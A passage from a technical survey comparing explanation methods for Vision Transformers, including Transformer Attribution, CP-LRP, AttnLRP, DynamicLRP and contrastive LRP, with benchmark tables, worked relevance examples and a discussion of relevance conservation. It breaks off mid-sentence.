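When the maps explained the correct class instead of the predicted one, Transformer Attribution improved to 16.04 most-relevant-first and 55.04 least-relevant-first. Grad-CAM improved slightly, to 33.56 and 42.02. Partial LRP's scores stayed the same and full LRP's changed by only 0.01, because their maps barely depended on the class. The predicted and correct classes differ only for images that the model misclassifies, so Transformer Attribution's improvement of about one point in each order comes entirely from those images.

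They also compared the maps with outlines that people had drawn of the objects in 4,276 ImageNet images. Pixel accuracy is the percentage of pixels that a thresholded map correctly labels as object or background. Mean intersection over union (mIoU) divides the area shared by the predicted and true regions by the total area they cover together. Mean average precision (mAP) does not require a threshold.

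| Method | Pixel accuracy | mIoU | mAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full LRP | 51.09 | 32.89 | 55.68 |
| Grad-CAM | 64.44 | 40.82 | 71.60 |
| Last-block attention | 67.84 | 46.37 | 80.24 |
| Attention rollout | 73.54 | 55.42 | 84.76 |
| Partial LRP | 76.31 | 57.94 | 84.67 |
| Transformer Attribution | 79.70 | 61.95 | 86.03 |

These scores measure plausibility rather than faithfulness. Partial LRP does better than rollout on two of the three measures, although its perturbation gap was smaller.

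An ablation, which removes parts of a method to see what each contributes, gave these results for the predicted class:

| Version of Transformer Attribution | Most-relevant-first | Least-relevant-first | Gap | Pixel accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 17.03 | 54.16 | 37.13 | 79.70 |
| Attention weights in place of their gradients | 18.23 | 52.88 | 34.65 | 77.66 |
| Last block only | 18.01 | 52.43 | 34.42 | 78.32 |
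| Second block from the input only | 27.33 | 37.42 | 10.09 | 60.30 |

Using the last block alone gives 93% of the complete method's gap, so combining it with the other eleven blocks adds less than three points. Chefer and colleagues concluded that most of their advantage comes from multiplying their version of relevance by the attention gradients. Partial LRP also uses the last block, but its gap is 3.57 points smaller than the last-block version's.

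### Better explanations or less noise?

Partial LRP's 29-point lead over full LRP could mean that it explains the model better, or only that it avoids the lower blocks, where full LRP becomes unstable. The maps also differ in resolution, since a partial-LRP map interpolates between 196 values while a full-LRP map has 50,176 separate pixels. Masking the top pixels hides compact regions if the map is smooth and scattered specks if it is noisy, and the model may react differently to each, regardless of how well the map explains it. Chefer and colleagues reported no score for full LRP summed within patches, which would have separated the effect of resolution from that of depth.

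Last-block attention is a partial control for partial LRP because it uses the same block, row and interpolation, but no relevance. Its gap is still 20 points larger than full LRP's. A smooth map taken from near the output can therefore gain about two thirds of partial LRP's lead over full LRP without explaining anything about the class score. The remaining 9 points come from using the relevance of each attention weight instead of the weight itself, and they are better evidence that partial LRP captures something about the prediction.

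The poor score of the second block from the input suggests that the lower blocks are noisy, but it could also come from making the map from the class token's row alone. Early in the network, much of the information that will later reach the class token is still moving between patches. The class token's row doesn't show this movement, so the map would be poor even if the relevance contained no noise.

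*SkipPLUS* (Mehri, Fayyaz and colleagues, 2024) tested the effect of depth more directly. It used DecompX, which splits each token's vector into contributions from the input tokens and carries these forward through the network. Starting from the first layers produced noisy maps, and starting later could improve the scores considerably. Since the best starting layer is hard to choose, SkipPLUS computes one map for each starting layer in the upper half of the network and adds the maps together.

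SkipPLUS was evaluated on 5,000 ImageNet images with two ViTs, by removing patches from the token sequence instead of painting over them. DecompX with SkipPLUS performed best overall, ahead of plain DecompX. SkipPLUS also brought Gradient × Input, which is equivalent to the plain proportional rule at every layer, into the top-performing methods. This suggests that much of the problem with the proportional rule lies in the lower half of the network.

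Another experiment complicates this picture. Su and Luo (2026), in *What Helps—and What Hurts*, introduced BiCAM, which combines attention, values and gradients within each block and then adds the blocks together. They varied the number of blocks on ViT-B/16 with photographs from the VOC 2012 collection:

| Blocks used, counted from the output | Perturbation gap | Overlap with object (IoU) |
|---|---|---|
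| 12 | 0.475 | 0.284 |
| 8 | 0.463 | 0.370 |
| 4 | 0.457 | 0.209 |
| 1 | 0.350 | 0.149 |

Including the lowest four blocks reduced the overlap with the object by 23% but slightly increased the perturbation gap. Lower blocks therefore contain information that improves the perturbation score, at least when a method uses each block separately instead of passing relevance down through all of them. Using only the last block also gave much worse results than using the whole network, unlike in the ablation of Transformer Attribution.

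Plain attention also did better when combined across layers. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) compares rollout, which combines it this way, with last-block attention on the small ViT-Tiny model. On one dataset, rollout had a most-relevant-first area of 0.211, against 0.367 for the last block (lower is better). On MVTec, rollout again did better than the last block, but both did worse than RISE, a method that hides random parts of the image and records how the output changes.

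Carrying relevance to the input can also work, since CP-LRP does so and scored well with the γ-rule. Partial LRP probably beat full LRP in 2021 mainly because it produced smooth maps and avoided layers that the full LRP of the time handled badly. Relevance itself can explain only partial LRP's lead over plain attention, which was smaller than its lead over full LRP.

### The product no longer divides up the score

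Chefer and colleagues proved that their normalisation keeps the total of the relevance $R^{(b)}$ at 1 in every layer, but this doesn't hold for the final map $C$. Multiplying by gradients changes the units, and setting negative entries to zero discards the evidence against the class. Adding identity matrices and multiplying across blocks change the total again. A patch with a value of 0.3 in the final map therefore doesn't account for 30% of the logit, and the map can't show that a patch counted against the class.

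Even the order of the patches depends on the scale of the logits, which doesn't affect the predicted class. If the weights and biases of the final linear layer are doubled, every logit doubles and the model still picks the same class for every image. The relevance $R^{(b)}$ also stays the same, because it starts from 1 whatever the size of the logit. But the gradients double, so the one-step terms in the product double while the two-step terms quadruple. A patch that matters mainly through two-step routes can then overtake one that contributes to the class token directly. The same doubling would change an ordinary LRP map at most in scale.

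This objection doesn't invalidate the perturbation scores, which depend only on the ranking of patches. But Transformer Attribution can't show how much a patch contributed.

Su and Luo particularly criticise methods for discarding negative evidence. BiCAM keeps both signs, so in a photograph with an elephant and a zebra, it can mark the zebra as evidence against "tusker". When Su and Luo set ImageNet patches to zero one at a time, the gap was 0.382 for BiCAM and 0.340 for Transformer Attribution. AGCAM, a gradient-and-attention method that produces only positive maps, reached 0.369, so BiCAM's higher score doesn't show that keeping the signs makes a map more faithful.

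### Gradients without LRP

In their follow-up paper, Chefer and colleagues replaced the relevance of each attention weight with the attention weight itself:

$$\bar A^{(b)}=I+\mathbb{E}_h\!\left[\left(\nabla A^{(b)}\odot A^{(b)}\right)^{+}\right].$$

The rest of the method stays the same for a ViT. They repeated the earlier test on ViT-B:

| Method and explained class | Most-relevant-first | Least-relevant-first | Gap |
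|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer Attribution, predicted | 17.03 | 54.16 | 37.13 |
| Gradient-only version, predicted | 17.32 | 54.61 | 37.29 |
| Transformer Attribution, correct | 16.04 | 55.04 | 39.00 |
| Gradient-only version, correct | 16.72 | 55.67 | 38.95 |

The gradient-only version scores slightly worse when the most relevant parts of the image are removed first and slightly better when the least relevant parts are removed first, so the gap between the two tests is practically the same for both versions. The follow-up paper lists partial LRP's scores under the heading "LRP", although full LRP had scored much worse.

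Chefer and colleagues found a larger difference on VisualBERT, a model that answers questions about images, when they removed the words of the question in order of relevance. With the most relevant words removed first, the area was 31.66 for the gradient-only version and 33.91 for Transformer Attribution. With the least relevant removed first, it was 52.79 for the gradient-only version and 49.68 for Transformer Attribution. The two methods were nearly equal when the test removed image regions. Chefer and colleagues concluded that LRP was unnecessary, even in models that use only self-attention. The gradient-only version is also much easier to implement, because it needs only the attention weights and their gradients, while LRP needs a special rule for every layer.

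Multiplying an attention weight by its gradient is Gradient × Input applied to that weight, so the successor method still uses a simple form of relevance. The experiment shows only that more elaborate propagation rules add little to a method that already multiplies by gradients and then combines the blocks. It didn't test LRP variants that conserve relevance all the way to the input.

### Work from 2025 and 2026

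The methods and the test remain in use. *[Re] Improving Interpretation Faithfulness for Vision Transformers* (2025) is a replication study that builds on the code of Chefer and colleagues and uses both removal orders. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) applies Transformer Attribution to ViTs before and after pruning, and compares each map with a random one on the same image. It inserts pixels into a blank image in order of relevance. Before pruning, the area under the curve was 0.20 higher than for a random order. This comparison helps because a ViT may recognise an image from a random subset of its pixels, which would give any map a good insertion score.

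In *Faithful Attention Attribution in Vision Transformers for Chest X-Ray Interpretation*, Šula (2026) added sparse autoencoders to the gradient-only version. A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that rewrites a token's numbers as a few active features, which are often easier to interpret. Šula multiplied each feature's activation by its gradient and used the results to strengthen or weaken the attention to each patch. Across chest X-rays, endoscopy images and ordinary photographs, the perturbation score improved by 1.8–10.8%. Two other measures of faithfulness improved more, by about 10–43%.

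Jo, Jang and Park (2026), in *Decision-Aware Attention Propagation for Vision Transformer Explainability*, returned to rollout and changed what it multiplies. Their method, DAP, scales the attention between two tokens by the Grad-CAM importance of both before combining the blocks. They compared it with Transformer Attribution and with Attribution Rollout, another method that adds attribution signals to rollout. The test used 800 ImageNet images and four sizes of ViT, and it tracked the model's confidence as regions were removed or inserted. Subtracting the deletion area from the insertion area gives a score comparable to the perturbation gap:

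| Model | Attention rollout | Transformer Attribution | Attribution Rollout | DAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-T | 0.346 | 0.380 | 0.507 | 0.310 |
| ViT-S | 0.256 | 0.400 | 0.487 | 0.487 |
| ViT-B | 0.257 | 0.394 | 0.469 | 0.506 |
| ViT-L | 0.130 | 0.023 | 0.315 | 0.400 |

Transformer Attribution beat plain rollout on the three smaller models, as it had in 2021. On ViT-L, the largest, its score fell almost to zero, below rollout's. Mehri and colleagues found a similar weakness in its gradient-only successor, which fell behind Grad-CAM on another large model, EVA Large. The lead these methods had on ViT-B therefore doesn't carry over reliably to larger models.

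## How do CP-LRP and AttnLRP carry relevance through attention?

CP-LRP and AttnLRP carry relevance from the logit to the pixels. Both keep negative evidence, and neither needs rollout or an extra multiplication by gradients. In a ViT, they can use identical rules for linear layers, activation functions and normalisation, so they differ only inside attention. CP-LRP sends all of a head's relevance to the values. AttnLRP sends half to the values and half to the attention weights, and propagates that second half through the softmax to the queries and keys.

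### CP-LRP treats attention weights as constants

An attention head computes each number in its output as a weighted sum of values:

$$O_{jp}=\sum_i A_{ji}V_{ip}.$$

Here $j$ is the token that receives information, $i$ is a token that supplies it, and $p$ is a position in the vector. Both factors depend on the image, which is why the original rules double the relevance. Ali and colleagues avoid this by treating the attention weights $A_{ji}$ as constants during the explanation. The head then becomes a linear layer, and the ordinary proportional rule applies:

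$$R(V_{ip})=\sum_j\frac{A_{ji}V_{ip}}{O_{jp}}\,R(O_{jp}).$$

The shares for each output number sum to 1, so the values together receive all of the head's relevance. The queries and keys receive none.

CP-LRP takes its approach to attention from earlier work on LSTMs, recurrent networks in which gates (numbers between 0 and 1) control how much of a signal passes. When a gate multiplies a signal, the signal gets all the relevance and the gate gets none, which Arras and colleagues call the signal-take-all rule. CP-LRP treats an attention weight as a gate and a value as a signal.

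Holding the standard deviation constant as well reduces layer normalisation to two linear steps, subtracting the mean and dividing by a fixed number, so relevance no longer disappears there.

However, CP-LRP can't assign relevance to a token for its effect on where a head attends. Suppose a wheel in one patch makes the class token attend to another patch, which shows a number plate. CP-LRP assigns relevance to the plate's patch for the information the head takes from it, but none to the wheel's patch for causing the head to attend there. The wheel's patch can still receive relevance by other routes, such as through the values of a different head.

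Ali and colleagues did not test a ViT. In their closest experiment, they cut images of handwritten digits into irregular regions, fed them to a graph Transformer, and repeated the restoration test they had used on film reviews. CP-LRP scored 0.948 and plain Gradient × Input 0.942, while a random order scored 0.324. The new rules made little difference on these images, although they had clearly helped on text.

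Arras and colleagues note that the early implementations also did not apply an LRP rule to the activation functions in the feed-forward layers. ViTs normally use GELU, a smooth function that can give small negative outputs. For an input of 1, GELU returns 0.84 and has a slope of 1.08, so the plain gradient turns 1 unit of relevance into 1.29. For an input of −1, it turns 1 unit into −0.52. Later implementations pass the relevance through unchanged.

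### AttnLRP splits each product evenly

Achtibat and colleagues treat both factors of a product as variables and assign half the relevance to each. They derive this split in two ways.

The first uses a linear approximation. For a product $f=av$, each input times its derivative equals $av$, so the two contributions sum to $2f$ and the approximation needs a constant term of $-f$ to give the right output. Splitting that constant evenly between the two factors leaves each with $f/2$. Dropping the constant and rescaling the contributions to sum to $f$ gives the same result.

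The second uses Shapley values, a method from game theory that averages each input's contribution over all the orders in which the inputs could be introduced. If both factors start at zero, introducing the first leaves the product at zero, so the other contributes the whole product. Averaged over the two orders, each factor gets half. Unlike a split by size, this result doesn't change if one factor doubles and the other halves.

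A matrix product first adds up many such terms. AttnLRP divides relevance among the terms with the ε-rule and then splits each term in half:

$$R(A_{ji})=\sum_p\frac{A_{ji}V_{ip}}{2\,O_{jp}+\varepsilon}\,R(O_{jp}).$$

The formula for the values is the same, except that the sum runs over $j$. AttnLRP also uses this rule for the product of queries and keys.

AttnLRP uses the identity rule for normalisation, which is equivalent to treating the standard deviation as constant, as CP-LRP does. Achtibat and colleagues derive this rule by placing the reference point at zero instead of the actual input. At zero, each normalised number depends only on its own input, so that input receives all the relevance. Subtracting the mean and applying the learned scale and shift are linear steps and follow the ε-rule.

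### The softmax rule

For the softmax, the reference point is the actual input. Let $x_i$ be the scores of one query and $s_i$ the attention weights that the softmax computes from them. The derivative of weight $j$ with respect to score $i$ is

$$\frac{\partial s_j}{\partial x_i}=s_j(\delta_{ij}-s_i),$$

where $\delta_{ij}$ is 1 if $i=j$ and 0 otherwise. Raising a score increases its own weight and lowers all the others. Score $i$ contributes $x_i s_j(\delta_{ij}-s_i)$ to weight $j$. Dividing this by $s_j$, multiplying by the weight's relevance $R_j$ and summing over all weights gives the rule:

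$$R(x_i)=x_i\Big(R_i-s_i\sum_j R_j\Big).$$

The linear contributions don't add up to the actual attention weight. AttnLRP assigns the difference to a bias, which absorbs the corresponding relevance.

If two tokens have scores of ln 3 ≈ 1.10 and 0, the exponentials are 3 and 1, so the weights are 0.75 and 0.25. When the first weight has a relevance of 1 and the second has none, the first score receives 1.10 × (1 − 0.75) ≈ 0.27. The second score receives nothing because it is zero. The bias absorbs the remaining 0.73.

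If the second weight has the relevance instead, the first score receives 1.10 × (0 − 0.75) ≈ −0.82. This is negative because a higher first score takes attention away from the second token. The bias now absorbs 1.82, more than the total relevance being divided, so the rule does not simply pass on a fraction of the relevance.

No relevance gets through if the weights have relevances of 0.75 and 0.25, in proportion to their size. This happens when the two tokens have the same value, and moving attention from one to the other would then have no effect on the output. The rules for the product and the softmax can be combined to show this in general. For a single output number $O$ with relevance $R$ and token values $v_i$,

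$$R(x_i)=\frac{R}{2\,O}\,s_i\,x_i\,(v_i-O).$$

A score receives relevance only if its token's value differs from the weighted average that the head computes. The total relevance of all the scores is proportional to the covariance of scores and values, which is also the source of the error that Ali and colleagues found in Gradient × Input. AttnLRP keeps this term but halves it.

### Both methods on one head

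Suppose the two tokens above have values of 4 and 0. The head's output is 0.75 × 4 = 3, and its relevance is also 3.

| Receives relevance | CP-LRP | AttnLRP |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the first token | 3 | 1.50 |
| Value of the second token | 0 | 0 |
| Query | 0 | 0.21 |
| Key of the first token | 0 | 0.21 |
| Key of the second token | 0 | 0 |
| Softmax bias | 0 | 1.09 |

CP-LRP passes on all 3 units of relevance, while AttnLRP passes on 1.91, or 64%. If both tokens had a value of 4, AttnLRP would pass on exactly half, because no relevance would pass through the softmax.

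In AttnLRP, relevance shrinks as it passes through an attention head, but relevance that takes the skip connection around the head doesn't shrink in the same way. AttnLRP therefore gives attention less influence on the heatmap, relative to the skip connection, than CP-LRP does. Whether this is an error depends on whether the relevance absorbed in the head has anything to do with the input.

### Computing relevance with modified gradients

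Neither method needs a separate program for every rule. If each neuron's relevance is its activation times some quantity $g$, the ε-rule with a negligible ε becomes

$$R_i=\sum_j\frac{x_iw_{ij}}{z_j}\,z_jg_j=x_i\sum_j w_{ij}g_j.$$

The division by $z_j$ cancels, and the last sum is the one that passes an ordinary gradient back through a linear layer. A program can therefore compute relevances by running a normal backward pass with a few changes and multiplying the result by the input. Ali and colleagues proposed this for CP-LRP, and Arras and colleagues extended it to AttnLRP and proved that it gives the same relevances.

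| Operation | Backward step in CP-LRP | Backward step in AttnLRP |
|---|---|---|
| Linear layer (ε-rule) | Ordinary gradient | Ordinary gradient |
| Activation function | Output divided by input, in place of the slope | Same |
| Normalisation | Standard deviation held constant | Same |
| Attention weights × values | Gradient to the values only | Half the gradient to each factor |
| Softmax | No gradient | Ordinary gradient |
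| Queries × keys | No gradient | Half the gradient to each factor |

In PyTorch, calling `detach()` on a quantity makes it constant for the backward pass. CP-LRP needs one such call in each attention head and one in each normalisation layer. It runs at least as fast as Gradient × Input because it skips part of the gradient computation.

AttnLRP's special rule for softmax, shown in the table, is the ordinary gradient. Inside attention, AttnLRP differs from plain Gradient × Input by halving relevance at the two matrix products.

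The γ-rule does not reduce to an ordinary gradient, because it changes contributions according to their sign. The *Quickstart* guide for LXT, the software library that accompanies AttnLRP, takes the γ-rule from another library, zennit, and converts it to the same input-times-gradient form.

### Scores on ViT-B/16

Achtibat and colleagues ran both methods in their test on 3,200 ImageNet images, which set individual pixels to zero and recorded the logit. An appendix adds AttnLRP with the ε-rule, which makes it possible to separate the effect of the attention method from that of the rule in the linear layers:

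| Attention method | Rule in linear layers | Most-relevant-first (lower is better) | Least-relevant-first (higher is better) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CP-LRP | ε | 2.45 | 4.98 | 2.53 |
| AttnLRP | ε | 2.42 | 5.22 | 2.79 |
| CP-LRP | γ | 1.53 | 7.59 | 6.06 |
| AttnLRP | γ | 1.48 | 7.67 | 6.19 |

In the appendix, the two areas for AttnLRP with the ε-rule appear in swapped columns. This must be a mistake, because the gap would otherwise be negative.

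On this model, the choice of rule for the linear layers matters far more than the treatment of the softmax. Switching from the ε-rule to the γ-rule adds 3.53 to the gap of CP-LRP and 3.40 to that of AttnLRP, while switching from CP-LRP to AttnLRP adds 0.26 with the ε-rule and 0.13 with the γ-rule. The 0.13 is probably not sampling noise, since the standard error of each main score is about 0.02. AttnLRP was also slightly ahead on two larger ViTs.

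Among the other methods, Gradient × Input had a gap of 0.80, Integrated Gradients 1.54, and attention rollout 1.31. The gradient-only successor to Transformer Attribution reached 2.60, about the same as CP-LRP with the ε-rule. KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values by hiding random combinations of image segments, scored highest of these at 4.71. It used 2,000 samples for each explanation, while LRP needs a single backward pass.

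As with partial LRP, part of the gain could come from smoother maps alone. The areas for a random order and for rollout give some idea of this effect. A random order of pixels had an area of 4.71 in both directions. Rollout, whose maps vary only from patch to patch, had higher areas in both, at 4.87 most-relevant-first and 6.17 least-relevant-first. The network is apparently less affected by losing whole patches than by losing scattered pixels, whichever patches are removed.

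The γ-rule seems to help CP-LRP find pixels that matter more, since the most-relevant-first area fell from 2.45 to 1.53, whereas smoother maps alone would be expected to raise both areas. The least-relevant-first area rose by 2.61, and smoothness may account for part of that. With the ε-rule, this area was only 0.27 above random, so the original CP-LRP was good at finding important pixels in a ViT but poor at finding unimportant ones. Achtibat and colleagues did not report a test with relevance summed over patches, which would show how much of the γ-rule's advantage remains when pixel noise no longer affects the perturbation order.

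AttnLRP had a larger advantage in language models. On LLaMa 2-7b, replacing only CP-LRP's attention rules with those of AttnLRP raised the gap from 1.72 to 2.09 on film reviews and from 7.85 to 9.49 on Wikipedia text. Both gains are just over 20%, compared with 10% on ViT-B/16 with the ε-rule and 2% with the γ-rule. LLaMa's feed-forward layers also contain products of two computed quantities, and using AttnLRP's even split there raised the gaps further, to 2.50 and 10.93. A standard ViT's feed-forward layers have no such products, so AttnLRP has less to improve.

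For ViTs, Achtibat and colleagues also describe a version of the softmax rule that passes on only positive contributions:

$$R(x_i)=\sum_j\frac{(J_{ji}x_i)^+}{\sum_k(J_{jk}x_k)^++\tilde b_j^+}\,R_j.$$

Here $J_{ji}$ is the derivative of weight $j$ with respect to score $i$, and $\tilde b_j$ is the bias of the linear approximation. In the example with relevance only on the second weight, the first score would now receive 0 instead of −0.82. This version did better in their search than the simple softmax rule or CP-LRP's constant weights, but it takes more computation. They don't name a softmax rule in their final settings, so the score of 6.19 may come from this version rather than the simple formula. Where speed matters, they recommend skipping the softmax as CP-LRP does, since the two methods score almost the same on ordinary ViTs.

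Unlike CP-LRP, however, AttnLRP can show which queries and keys mattered, so it is more useful for studying why a head attends where it does, even if the two methods produce nearly identical pixel heatmaps.

### Choosing γ

The γ-rule has a free parameter, and theory doesn't determine its value. Achtibat and colleagues chose it with a grid search, trying different rules for each type of layer and measuring the perturbation gap. For the convolution that turns patches into tokens and for the linear layers outside attention, they compared γ values of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.25 with the z⁺-rule and an αβ-rule. They selected these settings for both CP-LRP and AttnLRP:

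| Layer | Rule |
|---|---|
| Convolution that creates the tokens | γ = 0.25 |
| Linear layers outside attention | γ = 0.05 |
| Layers that compute queries, keys and values | ε-rule |
| Output layer of the attention module | ε-rule |

More noise reduction is not always better. In the output layer of the attention module, the ε-rule clearly beat the γ-rule at all three γ values. In the layers that compute the queries, keys and values, the two rules performed similarly, and the researchers preferred the ε-rule because its scores varied less.

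Achtibat and colleagues do not state which images they used for the search, so these may overlap with the 3,200 test images. Overlap could hardly explain the γ-rule's gain of 3.5, because the search chose among only a few settings. The difference of 0.13 between AttnLRP and CP-LRP is small enough for such details to matter.

The choice of measure is a bigger concern than the choice of images. The search optimised the same kind of score that the researchers then reported, with pixels set to zero and the logit as output, so a different test might favour different settings. The researchers also tuned some competing methods, including SmoothGrad, AtMan and rollout, but left Integrated Gradients at its default settings.

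Other work on the same kind of model uses very different values of γ. *HiLRP* uses 0.25 for nearly all layers. *Always Keep Your Promises* (Lee and Millan Arias, 2025) uses 130 for the convolution and 0.001 for linear layers. The γ-rule is almost the same as the z⁺-rule at 130 and the ε-rule at 0.001.

LXT provides code that draws 15 heatmaps of one image with ViT-B/16 for users to compare by eye, one for each combination of three γ values in the convolution and five in the linear layers. This is easier than an extensive search, but it selects heatmaps for how plausible they look rather than how faithfully they reflect the model's computation.

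### DynamicLRP

Lee and Millan Arias introduced DynamicLRP to avoid writing new LRP code for every architecture. It assigns rules to elementary operations, such as additions and matrix products, instead of to whole layers. Most models use the same few operations, and rules for 47 operations covered 99.92% of the steps in 15 models, including ViT-B/16.

The main difficulty is that PyTorch stores only the values needed to compute gradients. The gradient of a sum doesn't depend on the numbers being added, so PyTorch discards them, but LRP needs them to divide the relevance. DynamicLRP postpones the division, leaves a placeholder called a promise, and continues backwards until it finds stored values from which it can recompute the missing numbers. It then divides the relevance. ViT-B/16 has 779 operations and requires 224 promises.

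Lee and Millan Arias propose splitting relevance among the inputs to an addition in proportion to their absolute values. As in Transformer Attribution, the shares can't grow without bound, but an input that lowered the sum receives relevance as if it had raised the sum.

In attention, their ViT experiment follows CP-LRP by sending relevance only through the values. They hid four patches at a time by replacing them with a blurred copy of the image, and ranked each patch by its most relevant pixel. Over 1,000 images, the results were:

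| Method | Perturbation gap |
|---|---|
| DynamicLRP | 1.46 |
| AttnLRP | 1.46 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.10 |
| Gradient × Input | −0.003 |
| Random order | −0.023 |

The paper's text names ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, as the source of the images, but the results caption names CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs.

The tie fits the finding that the softmax adds little on ViT-B/16, but the comparison doesn't isolate the softmax's effect because DynamicLRP also has its own rule for additions and its own γ values. The 1.46 also can't be compared with the 6.19 from the earlier experiment, which hid individual pixels and replaced them with zeros. DynamicLRP was faster than AttnLRP (9.7 explanations per second against 6.0) but used more memory (1.6 GB against 0.96 GB).

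### Does absorbed relevance count as lost?

The two methods differ more in how much relevance they conserve than in their perturbation scores. In a test on 200 images, *HiLRP* found that 29% of the relevance remained with AttnLRP's softmax rule and 82% with CP-LRP. It concludes that AttnLRP's maps no longer decompose the logit, so it uses CP-LRP by default.

Achtibat and colleagues count the absorbed relevance as preserved. They cite Bach and colleagues, who treated a bias as an extra neuron whose value is always 1. Such a neuron can receive relevance like any other, and including it leaves the total unchanged. Arras and colleagues, who include two of AttnLRP's inventors, say that the softmax rule does not conserve relevance between its inputs and outputs, but they consider the bias a good justification for this.

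Both sides agree on the arithmetic but disagree about what the total should include. The disagreement matters to anyone who reads a heatmap as shares of the logit. If the logit is 12 and 29% of it remains, the patch relevances sum to about 3.5. A patch with a relevance of 3 accounts for a quarter of the logit but 86% of the heatmap's total. Rescaling the map to sum to 12 would hide this difference. CP-LRP has the same problem to a lesser degree, since it loses 18% of the relevance, presumably because of biases and stabilisers elsewhere in the network.

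Achtibat and colleagues accept a bias in the softmax because attention weights are positive even when every score is zero, an argument that is sound within limits. They reject a bias in normalisation because the output of that step is zero when its input is zero.

But this argument justifies only part of what the bias absorbs. The bias also contains the error of the straight-line approximation, which grows as attention becomes more concentrated. In the example with scores of ln 3 and 0, the first weight is 0.75. It would be 0.5 if both scores were zero, so the scores account for a third of it, and the rule gives them a similar share, 27%. With scores of ln 99 and 0, the weight rises to 0.99 and the scores account for about half of it, but the rule gives them less than 5%. The softmax is almost flat there, so a small change in the score hardly affects the weight, even though the score is the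 reason the weight is high.

Achtibat and colleagues discuss this saturation and point out that relevance can still flow through the values. This keeps the explanation from breaking down, but when a head attends almost entirely to one token, AttnLRP assigns very little relevance to the queries and keys that produced that attention. CP-LRP assigns them none in any head. It conserves more relevance because it attributes the effect of the attention weights to the values, but the total relevance doesn't show whether that attribution is correct.

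The method that conserves more relevance also does not produce the better ranking, since AttnLRP's perturbation gap on ViT-B/16 was slightly larger. *HiLRP* also compared the methods using the Pointing Game, which checks whether the most relevant pixel lies on the object, on 100 images per model. On ViT-B, AttnLRP scored 0.78 and the CP-LRP-based method scored 0.70. On DeiT-B, which has the same architecture but was trained differently, the CP-LRP-based method scored higher, with 0.90 to AttnLRP's 0.84.

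## Can contrastive LRP make a Vision Transformer's map specific to one class?

CP-LRP and AttnLRP explain one logit at a time. If fur raises the logits for "dog" and "wolf" equally, it can get high relevance in both maps, although it doesn't help the model choose between the two classes. Contrastive LRP subtracts the relevance of other classes, which leaves mainly the evidence that favours the target class. The two main variants, CLRP and SGLRP, made maps more class-specific on convolutional networks. Neither appears to have been tested on a ViT in published work, so the case for using them there is based on related methods and the mathematics.

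### Why maps for different classes look alike

In *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation*, Gu, Yang and Tresp (2018) computed LRP maps for the convolutional networks AlexNet, VGG16 and GoogLeNet. They used the z⁺-rule in every layer except the first, where they used a variant for inputs with a limited range. For each image, they made one map for each of the three most probable classes and a fourth for ten classes drawn at random from the top 100. The four maps were almost identical. In pictures with a zebra and an elephant, the map for each class marked both animals.

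Gu and colleagues attributed this to ReLU activations and max pooling. ReLU outputs zero for negative inputs, and max pooling keeps only the largest value in each small region. Neurons zeroed by ReLU or dropped by max pooling receive no relevance for any class, so the same neurons carry relevance in every class's map.

Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) rejected this explanation in *When Explanations Lie*, which analyzed the rank-one problem, in which some rules produce the same pattern from any starting relevance. They compared maps for the correct class and a random class using SSIM, a similarity measure that equals 1 for identical images. Methods with the rank-one problem scored very close to 1, while the others scored between 0.4 and 0.8. The plain proportional rule passes relevance through the same ReLU and pooling layers but doesn't have the problem, so those layers aren't enough to cause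 it.

A standard ViT has neither ReLU nor max pooling, but the rank-one problem can still arise if the LRP rules pass on only positive contributions. Chefer and colleagues used such rules in linear layers, and full and partial LRP each scored nearly the same whether the map was for the predicted or the correct class. *LeGrad* (2024) repeated this result for partial LRP. CP-LRP and AttnLRP keep both signs, so their maps should differ more between classes even without contrastive LRP.

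### CLRP subtracts the map of an opposite concept

Gu and colleagues proposed contrastive LRP, or CLRP, as a remedy. It computes an ordinary map $R$ for the target class and a second map for a "dual" concept, such as "non-zebra" when the target is "zebra". The result is the positive part of the difference:

$$R_{\mathrm{CLRP}}=\max(0,\;R-R_{\mathrm{dual}}).$$

Both maps distribute the same score, so pixels that matter equally for both cancel out. Setting negative values to zero then removes the pixels that favour the dual concept.

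CLRP1, one of two versions of the dual, spreads the target's logit evenly over all the other classes and propagates it back from there. With three classes and a target logit of 6, the dual starts with 3 at each of the other two classes. Subtracting the dual is the same as starting a single backward pass from (6, −3, −3), whose entries sum to zero.

CLRP2 keeps the target's output neuron but reverses the sign of its weights in the last layer. Suppose the target's logit receives contributions of 2 and −1 from two neurons. In the target map, the z⁺-rule gives all the relevance to the first neuron. After the reversal, the contributions are −2 and 1, so the second neuron gets all the relevance in the dual map. CLRP2 also works for neurons inside the network. Gu and colleagues used a picture of a toyshop to test it on eight neurons of VGG16. The neurons' LRP maps were nearly identical, while the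 CLRP2 maps highlighted different toys for most of the neurons.

CLRP2 doesn't work with the ε-rule. Without a bias, reversing every weight changes the sign of both the contributions and their sum, so the shares stay at 2 and −1. The dual map is identical to the target map, so their difference is zero. The generalised γ-rule for ViTs has the same symmetry. CLRP2 therefore needs something like the z⁺-rule in the last layer, even if the rest of the network uses the rules of CP-LRP or AttnLRP.

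### SGLRP weights the other classes by probability

CLRP1 penalises all other classes equally. On ImageNet, with 1,000 classes and a target logit of 6, each of the other classes starts with a relevance of about −0.006, whether or not it is a plausible alternative to the target. Iwana, Kuroki and Uchida (2019), in *Explaining Convolutional Neural Networks using Softmax Gradient Layer-wise Relevance Propagation*, considered this penalty arbitrary. They noticed that CLRP had more difficulty when the dataset contained many classes similar to the target, such as ImageNet's roughly 60 kinds of bird.

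Their method, SGLRP, starts from the gradient of the target's softmax probability with respect to each logit. If $p_t$ is the probability of the target class and $p_k$ that of class $k$, the starting relevance is

$$R_k=\begin{cases}p_t(1-p_t) & \text{if } k=t,\\ -p_t\,p_k & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

For class probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, SGLRP starts from (0.21, −0.14, −0.07). These values also sum to zero, but the class with a probability of 0.2 gets twice the penalty of the class with 0.1. The rest of the backward pass uses ordinary LRP rules, and SGLRP sets negative values in the final map to zero.

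### Contrast can't add class information

For a given image, the ε-, γ- and z⁺-rules multiply relevance by fractions that depend only on the network's activations and weights. The result is therefore linear in the starting relevance. If $m_k$ is the map that results from starting with 1 unit at class $k$, the two examples give

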